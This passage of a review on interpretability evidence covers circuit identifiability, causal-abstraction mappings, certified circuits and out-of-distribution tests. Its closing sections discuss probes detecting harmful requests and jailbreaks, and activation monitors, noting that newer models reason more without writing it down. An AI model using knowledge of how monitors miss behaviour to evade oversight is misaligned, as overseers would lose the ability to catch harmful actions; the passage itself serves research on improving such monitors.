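| Bracket networks closest to NESTED | Track depth and reject negative values | Yes | Mostly | Often | Mixed | – | – |
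| Two-step facts | Look up one fact, then another | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Modular addition | Add angles on circles | Yes | No wider set exists | Yes | Yes | Largely | – |
| Maze pictures (DT-Net) | Fill dead ends | Yes | Larger grids yes, new starts no | Some evidence | – | – | – |
| Maze agent | Locate the cheese and go to it | Yes | Often | Often | Partly | – | – |
| Othello | Track the board and find legal moves | Yes | Yes, for a withheld opening | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mixed |
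| Orbits | Compute the force from Newton's law | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | Poor |

DT-Net solves mazes far larger than any in its training data, but researchers know little about its intermediate steps. They know a lot about the two-step network's circuit, yet that network fails on every combination of unpractised facts. So strong evidence for one of these claims can be very weak evidence for another.

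### When a network implements an algorithm

To say that a network's steps match an algorithm, researchers need a definition of matching. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base theirs on causal abstraction. Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does, so two squares and two circles get a yes, and two squares with a circle and a star get a no. Here are two circuits that solve it:

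- Circuit A computes B₁ (whether the left pair matches) and B₂ (whether the right pair matches), and answers yes if B₁ = B₂.
- Circuit B computes D₁ (whether the left pair matches) and D₂ (the answer to the whole task, worked out from all four objects in one step), and then copies D₂.

Circuit B has no separate variable for whether the right pair matches. But the right pair matches exactly when D₁ = D₂, so anyone can redescribe Circuit B's variables as Circuit A's. Every intervention on Circuit A then has a counterpart in Circuit B, though some are contrived. For example, setting B₁ to 0 in Circuit A corresponds to fixing D₁ at 0 in Circuit B and rewiring D₂ to indicate whether the right pair differs.

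Geiger and colleagues define a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after a permitted redescription of this kind. Their definition doesn't specify which redescriptions are permitted. Earlier work on a neural network trained on the pairs task had found that rotating the activations revealed Circuit A, but looking at sets of individual neurons did not. Geiger and colleagues count even contrived cases as implementation, because a researcher can learn from the redescription exactly how to control the output, but they say that not every such case is a good explanation.

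They argue that an implementation claim helps predict behaviour on new inputs when the network can fit those inputs into the same algorithm. For example, if a network that uses Circuit A to compare shapes and faces is given two upward arrows as its right pair, it only has to set B₂ to "match", and the rest of the circuit works as before.

The two-step network suggests that this condition isn't quite enough. With unpractised facts, the bridge entity takes the right value, but the next lookup fails. B₂ has only two possible values, so training exercised the later steps on both, but it didn't exercise the next lookup on all 2,000 possible values of the bridge entity. A prediction about new inputs therefore needs evidence that the later steps can handle the values those inputs produce.

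Mistakes also make it hard to say what a network has learned. A network that follows Circuit A except on one input strictly implements a different algorithm, one with an exception for that input. A researcher who says that it learned Circuit A and made a mistake is choosing a simpler but slightly less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to do so: the simpler description may predict more, or the larger system may treat the exception as an error and tend to correct it.

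### Many explanations that pass the same tests

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one small XOR network. They also trained networks of other sizes on simple logic gates. When they found circuits first and then interpreted them, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as they widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five. When they started from candidate algorithms and looked for matching activations, it rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the choice to one.

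Some of these explanations probably agree only on the inputs the researchers tested, in which case testing more inputs would separate them. Others may all be correct because the network does the same job in several ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a large language model in which several pathways produce the same answer at the same time, each using a different part of the text. Two explanations may also make the same predictions everywhere. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but predict the same experimental results.

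The problem isn't limited to tiny networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a model's size that different sets of connections must add up to nearly the same output. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, these small differences don't change it. The proof doesn't show how often researchers will come across such circuits.

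*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This matters for unfamiliar inputs if models have lower confidence there.

The choice between circuits can also matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits for copying did the same job, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. When two circuits would behave differently, reporting only the one the search happened to find is not enough.

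### When the mapping does the work

The more freely researchers can map activations to an algorithm's variables, the more explanations are acceptable. Distributed alignment search uses linear mappings, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible mapping is acceptable, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that each layer keeps different inputs distinguishable, that activations at each layer can produce every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do.

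Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input. A flexible enough mapping can then compute what the algorithm would do with that input and output an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. In that case the mapping is running the algorithm, so the match reveals almost nothing about the network.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the person giving something was the first or the second one named. With a small reversible neural network as the mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear mappings were more informative, because in the largest model their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned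 the task, although it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

The perfect scores came from held-out prompts, so an ordinary test set did not expose the problem. But when Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, accuracy was low, which shows that an explanation can overfit familiar data just as a network can.

Geiger and colleagues relate the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who pointed out that a loose definition of computation lets almost any physical system implement almost any program. They accept the theorem but keep their definition, arguing that implementation alone was never meant to guarantee a good explanation. Researchers usually see only a sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict the rest, including what happens after more training, and a contrived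 mapping does little to help them do so.

This seems right, but it depends heavily on the choice of mapping. One argument for linear mappings is that later parts of a network can easily use information in linear form. There are known exceptions in small recurrent networks, though Geiger and colleagues knew of none for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear mappings, but admit that they can't justify the intuition formally. A researcher can still test a mapping on new names without settling how networks encode information.

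### Defining an algorithm by what a network learns next

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes a definition in which a network's algorithm depends on how quickly the network learns other tasks. This definition doesn't involve matching parts of the network to steps of an algorithm.

Suppose a network computes 2x + 2. It might double x and then add 2, or it might add 1 and then double the result. The two algorithms give the same answer for every x, so no input-output test of this network can distinguish them. They differ in what has to change when the network is retrained. To compute 4x + 2, a network that doubles first only has to change its multiplier, while one that adds first has to change both numbers, because the new function is 4(x + 0.5). The reverse is true for 4x + 4, which is 4(x + 1).

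Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, trained 100 small networks to compute 2x + 2. They then fine-tuned each network on six pairs of tasks, with one task in each pair favouring doubling first and the other favouring adding first. They attributed an algorithm to a network if it learned the tasks favoured by that algorithm faster in at least five of the six pairs. By this test, 13 networks doubled first, 54 added first and 33 did neither consistently. If either task in each pair had been equally likely to be learned faster, only about 22 of the 100 networks would have been assigned an algorithm.

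The difference was hard to find by other means. Accuracy outside the training range did not reveal it. Neither did probes, which could recover both 2x and x + 1 from every layer, unsurprisingly, since each is a simple linear function of the input. Other ways of comparing activations and weights detected it weakly at best. The relevant parts may exist, and nobody has found the right measurement.

A hand-built network shows the main drawback of the definition. Its parts plainly double first. When Morrison and colleagues trained it on new tasks with ordinary gradient descent, it learned as a network that doubles first should. When they added a penalty for differences between its weights, it learned like one that adds first. Its weights were the same at the start of both tests, so under the definition its "algorithm" depended on how they planned to train it. Morrison accepts this consequence.

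That is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know what a fixed network will do with a new input, but learning speed is directly relevant to someone who plans to fine-tune the network. The inductive bias scores for Othello depended on the training procedure in a similar way.

### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, avoid a yes-or-no verdict by grading the internal organisation behind an ability:

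- Conceptual understanding means having a feature that unites different descriptions of the same thing.
- State-of-the-world understanding means connecting features into facts and keeping track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with the board.
- Principled understanding means replacing many memorised facts with a compact circuit, as in modular addition.

One example of a concept is a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can influence the output, but weaker evidence about what it does in ordinary use, because the activation was so extreme.

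Beckmann and Queloz stress that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with crude ones in the same model. A model may use its board representation on one input and a shortcut on another, so the question of whether language models understand in general may have no single answer.

The grades are much less informative about the range of inputs a mechanism can handle. The modular addition network has the highest kind of understanding in this scheme, but it can't add any number outside its table. A compact general circuit may cover every case within a narrow domain and nothing outside it, so we need to state its range separately.

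### Explaining a model's score

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a more demanding standard. In *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of tiny trained models, explaining a model means estimating its loss (its average error) from its weights instead of from a sample of its answers. In practice, ARC often estimates accuracy, a closely related measure.

ARC judges these estimates by comparing them with random testing that uses the same amount of computation, and by a method called surprise accounting. Surprise accounting measures in bits how unlikely the coincidences are that an explanation requires us to check, then adds how surprising the model's accuracy still is given the explanation. For a full understanding, the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model.

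The smallest model that ARC analyses has ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to find the position of the second-largest, which is just the smaller one. Its choice depends on the sign of

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in different regions of the plane. In the regions that contain the line x₀ = x₁, they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The model is therefore wrong only in a thin wedge next to that line, which gives an error rate of about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. The checks cost about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the optimisation, so it considers the model fully understood.

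An explanation like this also helps predict the model's errors on unfamiliar data. The wedge contains only near-ties, so the error rate should rise sharply on inputs where the two numbers are almost equal. A random test on ordinary inputs would rarely include such inputs.

Larger models are harder to understand. ARC thinks it more or less understands a model with 32 weights, but not one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC identified neurons in this model that track quantities such as the largest number so far, and used related features to build a larger model by hand that was 99% accurate. But it couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to the hand-built ones, or derive the trained model's accuracy well enough to compete with random testing. Knowing a good algorithm for a task therefore isn't enough to explain how well a particular network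 does it.

ARC's standard also doesn't require the explanation to include a recognisable algorithm. A long calculation that gave the right score would pass, even if it didn't help a person understand what the model had learned. ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach.

### Prediction and truth

Li and colleagues, who predicted which rules bracket networks would follow, ask for much less than ARC does. They draw on a dispute in the philosophy of science between realists, who think that successful theories describe things that exist, such as quarks, and instrumentalists, who think that theories are for predicting what we observe. Li and colleagues treat hierarchical structure as part of their own scientific model of a network, and they consider that model good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour. They point out that geneticists learn a lot from correlations,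 and that editing a single gene can disturb unrelated processes, much as ablating part of a network can.

Li and colleagues also use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation: the function a system computes, the steps and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. They say their approach targets the function and the steps, but their evidence is much stronger for the function. A network can follow NESTED with or without hierarchical heads, so knowing that it follows the rule doesn't tell us which steps it uses.

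A realist can reply that a correlation is reliable only for networks like those already studied, and that knowing the cause helps us tell when it will fail. In the bracket study, hierarchical heads predicted the rule less well when the training settings were unfamiliar. Knowing the cause can also suggest how to change a network. The account of the two-step circuit led to two repairs that worked, and it is hard to see how a correlation between attention patterns and accuracy could have led to either.

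An instrumentalist could fairly answer that these successes are also predictions, about interventions instead of inputs. This narrows the dispute to whether predicting the network's answers is enough. The realist has the better case if we also want to repair the network or use it in new conditions.

Identifiability is a harder problem for realists, because they need a reason to call one explanation true when many pass the same tests. They could believe only what those explanations have in common. For modular addition, that would be the circles and frequencies that the Clock and Pizza algorithms share.

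### Which claims hold up

Current tests that match parts of a network to steps of an algorithm often can't single out one algorithm, and if any mapping is allowed, they can rule out almost none. They therefore give little support to the idea that a network has a single true algorithm that researchers can find this way. It is still worth claiming, more narrowly, that under a stated kind of mapping, interventions on the network match the algorithm on stated inputs, including values not used to fit the mapping.

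We can learn what information is available in a network from its readable variables, and what information it can use from its causal variables. Neither is enough to draw a conclusion about the whole algorithm. Whether a network transfers easily depends on the training method as well as the network, so it may transfer easily with one way of fine-tuning but not another.

The claim about wider answers, that a network answers correctly on a wider set of inputs, is probably closest to what people mean when they say it has learned a rule. If that set is small enough to check completely, researchers can test the claim without deciding what an algorithm is or which mappings to allow. If the set has no limit, as with parity, they can't check every input, so the claim depends partly on a claim about the network's steps and shares its uncertainty.

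## Standards of evidence for interpreting large models

Nobody can list every prompt a large language model might receive, and researchers rarely have a second version of the model trained from a different seed.

The failures in smaller networks suggest six checks on claims about what a large model has learned. The table lists the main difficulty of applying each check to a large model and someone who has tried it.

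| Check | Main cost for a large model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State which inputs the explanation covers | Time to define and write the variants | Rai and colleagues, 32 variants of four tasks |
| Predict behaviour on withheld kinds of input before looking | New inputs with known answers | Huang and colleagues, ten changes to prompts |
| Repeat interventions on shifted data | More runs for every component and kind of input | Li and colleagues, 270 bracket networks |
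| Compare several seeds | Pretraining again, unless other copies exist | Trott, four sizes of Pythia |
| Compare with random networks and rival explanations | Repeating the analysis for each one | Sutter and colleagues, untrained Pythia models |
| Check errors as well as successes | Collecting enough errors | Zhang, Geng and colleagues, GPT-2 small |

Stating which inputs were used to find a circuit takes almost no computation and lets readers see what hasn't been tested. Researchers who find a circuit using only questions about the first of eight boxes should say so, because it may fail on questions about the eighth.

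Interventions take more computation. Ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on 10,000 prompts, 1,000 of each of ten kinds, takes 1.44 million runs, and the largest current models are thousands of times bigger. A gradient-based estimate like the one de Varda and colleagues used can score every unit from a few runs per prompt, so researchers need to ablate only the highest-scoring units. Like ablation, though, it can miss a component whose function another component duplicates.

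Collecting errors takes many prompts when a model rarely makes them. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on fewer than 1% of indirect-object prompts, so finding 500 errors takes about 57,000 prompts. Rewording the task to make it harder produces errors faster and also tests the circuit on inputs from a different distribution.

### A shared test of prediction

Predicting a model's answers in advance matters because a researcher who has already seen them can usually find an explanation that fits. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition built around such predictions, using problems and models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems.

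Participants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. Their program has to predict whether the model will still be right on the changed versions. The changes include renaming variables, adding irrelevant information, introducing typos and removing a premise so that the problem has no solution. The organisers write each solution as a short program, which lets them generate many variants with known answers. A model counts as fragile on a problem if it gets most of the variants wrong, and the organisers leave out unclear cases.

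The plan was to use 150 training problems, 30 private test problems and at least eight models. Testing eight models on the 30 private problems would give 240 test cases. If those cases were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about three percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because each model is tested on the same 30 problems, so small differences between entries will be weak evidence that one is better than another.

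A workshop to present the results is scheduled for 11 December 2026. In the organisers' own trials on a model with 8 billion weights, a probe on the last input token predicted robustness with 58% accuracy (±7.5), and a classifier using the model's confidence during reasoning reached 69% (±10). Guessing would give 50%. These ranges are too wide to rank the two methods.

The rules also allow entries that use only token probabilities and other outputs, so a winning entry may reveal nothing about mechanisms. The most informative comparison would be between the best method that uses activations and the best one that doesn't. A baseline that is given only the model's identity and the problem's difficulty would also be useful, since some models may be more fragile than others.

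This kind of test is expensive because expert mathematicians help prepare the problems and the organisers offer teams up to 10,000 hours on H200 GPUs. But it directly checks whether someone can predict failures on changed inputs, which a persuasive case study does not.

### Comparing explanations with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

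*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates. This involves making three choices explicit: the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

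where D measures how far apart two answers are. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case. Each swap is a question, D is 0 when the predicted and actual outputs agree and 1 when they differ, and the accuracy is 1 − L.

In the two-bit network, the hypothesis that h₁ stores the first bit has an error of 0 if the questions cover only the training inputs, and 5/16 if they cover all four inputs. Both figures are correct, so a reader needs to know which questions each one is based on.

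To test whether an explanation reflects what a network learned, a researcher applies the same method to B networks with random weights. If k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 100 random networks and none scoring as well, p is about 0.01. The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment in film reviews.** Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT.
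- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised copies.
- **Locations of places.** In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the initial embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

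A random network still passes on information about the words in a review, and a probe can use that information to guess the sentiment. The first result therefore means that the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that BERT learned to compute sentiment, not that BERT lacks information about it.

The right control depends on the claim. Randomly rotating a layer's activations mixes its neurons together, so it is a good control for the claim that individual neurons have special meanings. But it can't show that a probe is misleading, because an ordinary linear probe can undo the rotation.

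Some controls, such as shuffling labels, need at most one extra run of the model. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05 for a single claim, but testing each of BERT's 12 layers with a simple correction for multiple tests would take at least 239. Methods that rely on a trained tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, also require retraining it for each random network.

Beating random networks is a weak test of claims about unfamiliar inputs. The AND circuit in the two-bit network would pass this test on the training inputs. To expose its flaw, researchers need a rival explanation, such as copying the first bit, and an input on which the two disagree. Finding rivals takes thought more than computation, and researchers can easily miss one.

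When several explanations fit the evidence, the paper recommends reporting all of them. It says researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation they allow if a method fits too many to the same data, but need more varied interventions if the network has several pathways that can each produce the answer. Asking fewer questions can't reduce the number of explanations, because one that answers every question perfectly will still do so when some are removed.

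### Certified circuits

Circuit searches can return different circuits after small changes to the set of examples. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) aim to guarantee that adding, removing or replacing a limited number of examples will not change the result.

Their method works with any circuit search:

1. Make 1,000 random subsets of the examples, deleting each example with probability p.
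2. Run the search on every subset.
3. Keep a component if the search selects it in more than a fraction τ of the subsets, after allowing for sampling error. Leave out the rest, including components with no clear result either way.

If someone changes r examples, a random subset contains none of them with probability pʳ. The changes can therefore affect at most a fraction 1 − pʳ of the votes. A component selected more than τ of the time keeps its majority as long as

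τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

For images, Anani and colleagues deleted each example with probability p = 0.6 and required a component to receive at least τ = 95% of the votes. At worst, one change to the dataset can then reduce the component's share to 55%, which is still a majority. Two changes could reduce it to 31%, so the guarantee covers only one. Covering five changes with the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the examples each time. Deleting that many is more practical with larger datasets, and the largest guarantee in the study covers 59 changes.

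Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same, but this bound guarantees only that each component keeps its majority. Suppose the search always selects a component unless one particular new example is present. Once someone adds that example, the search selects the component in only 60% of subsets, which is still a majority but is below the 95% needed to keep the component.

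The guarantee doesn't cover a change of distribution, which may replace every example. Anani and colleagues tested such changes separately by finding circuits for 100 ImageNet classes, such as "African crocodile", and running the circuits on other image collections. The table gives average accuracy for ResNet-101, an image classifier.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
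|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (in-distribution) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted images) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (images chosen to be difficult) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also smaller, but their accuracy scores are weak evidence that they explain the network. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. Removing components that support other classes can push a circuit toward giving the same answer every time. Anani and colleagues also report each method's accuracy at the circuit size that scored best on that same test.

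The full network is nearly always wrong on ImageNet-A, so a circuit that is right 94% of the time there must disagree with the network on most images. The circuit may have isolated useful features for recognising crocodiles, but it predicts the network's answers poorly.

A better result is that, when the researchers repeated the search on shifted images, certified circuits generally overlapped more with their original versions than ordinary circuits did. The exception was the ImageNet-O dataset, where the overlap varied widely for both. This suggests that certification removes some accidents of the dataset, though a stable circuit can still be wrong. In the two-bit network, for example, a search using only the training inputs would select h₁ every time, and certification would approve the AND circuit.

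Certification takes fairly little compute because the subsets can share stored computations. With 1,000 subsets, it took about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search. The only language model in the study was GPT-2 small, so the value of certification for large language models is still unknown.

### From one model to another

Even a stable and accurate circuit describes only one model. Trott proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another:

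- **Function:** the components do the same job.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar stage of training.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in similar ways.
- **Configuration:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott studied attention to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine seeds at each size. Heads that attend to the previous token usually appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score across all the models. Larger models developed the pattern earlier and more strongly. A researcher could reasonably expect to find such a head in another Pythia model, but not to find it in the same place.

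The analysis ran on a laptop because van der Wal and colleagues had already trained and published the models. Pretraining a frontier model nine times to check an explanation would be far too expensive. Researchers can compare different models instead, but these usually differ in their data and design as well as their seed.

None of the five correspondences directly concerns unfamiliar inputs. Heads in two models could perform the same function on ordinary text but stop doing so under conditions that differ between the models. Behaviour under a stated set of input shifts would be a useful sixth correspondence.

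### What small networks can tell us

Much of the best evidence that a network's internal mechanism and its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can diverge comes from small networks, where researchers can often check every input, know the true state behind it, or train hundreds of copies. Štefánik and colleagues accept that controlled tasks help develop interpretability methods but argue that such tasks contribute less to understanding frontier models.

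Random seeds may matter less in large models than results from small networks suggest. In the bracket task, the training data favoured neither rule, so small random differences could decide which one a network learned. Ordinary text probably contains at least a few examples that distinguish many competing rules, and a few can be enough to change which rule a network learns. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to ignore it.

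Language models trained from different seeds become more alike in some respects as they get larger. Fehlauer and colleagues found this for next-token predictions, and Trott found that the development of previous-token attention was more strongly correlated between larger models. But on questions that combine two facts, the range of scores across Pythia seeds was wider at 410 million weights than at 160 million, so seed effects on difficult inputs may not disappear with size.

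The importance of single heads probably transfers less well to large models. The smallest two-layer bracket networks have only four heads, so ablating one removes a quarter of them. The published indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, and other heads can compensate when one is missing. But this redundancy makes another lesson from the bracket networks more relevant to large models, because an ablation can look harmless on familiar inputs when a backup works only on those inputs.

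Small networks are most useful for showing that a method can fail. If a method gives the wrong explanation of a small network whose mechanism we know, it needs an extra check before anyone relies on it in a large model. Success is less informative, since a larger network may contain complications that the small one lacks. We can't infer from either result how often the method fails in large models.

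InterpBench, a benchmark that Štefánik and colleagues describe, uses partly artificial transformers with known algorithms planted inside them. Planting known mechanisms in larger models, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did in small ones, would make the setting more realistic while keeping a right answer to check interpretations against.

### Sparse autoencoders and harmful requests

Another way to judge an interpretability method is to compare it with simpler methods on a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders this way, using them to detect harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They hoped that a probe limited to a few readable features would ignore accidental details and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

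Researchers trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts, which came from different datasets and included new jailbreaks (instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards). Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

Ordinary linear probes, which can use the whole activation, were nearly perfect even on the out-of-distribution prompts. A probe using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on new in-distribution prompts, but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution ones. Testing only on in-distribution prompts would have missed most of this weakness.

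Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on out-of-distribution prompts when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded useful information. Friedman and colleagues' simplified attention heads failed similarly.

The autoencoders did help the team improve the data by revealing accidental differences between harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probes. But Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, could also find such problems with simpler methods. They found that adding autoencoders to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement across probing tasks that included shifted data.

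These experiments are good evidence that readable features don't automatically generalise better, and that a method's performance on out-of-distribution inputs needs a separate test. They don't rule out other uses of readable features. Smith and colleagues let an algorithm choose the features, whereas a person might recognise and discard a misleading one. An accurate linear probe also doesn't explain how the model recognises harm.

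Smith and colleagues deprioritised research on sparse autoencoders, although they still expected the autoencoders to help explore unexplained failures. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that by December 2025 the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems on which it could measure progress.

### Neurons and monitors

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic about reverse-engineering. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers should study a network's own neurons instead of training a second model to untangle them. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about 7% have two related jobs.

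Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and tools have changed since then, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Researchers who study neurons directly still need out-of-distribution tests, because they describe a neuron using the text they have examined. One of Cammarata's example neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who had labelled the neuron from the spelling alone would have failed to predict its response to the full phrase.

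Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning may leave out more.

Anthropic already uses monitors that read activations, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. That caution seems right, because a monitor has to detect kinds of misbehaviour that were not in its training data. A fair test would withhold whole kinds of misbehaviour from training and measure how many cases the monitor misses at an acceptable rate of false alarms. That rate has to be very low, because if one action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions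 will raise about 100 false alarms for each harmful action.
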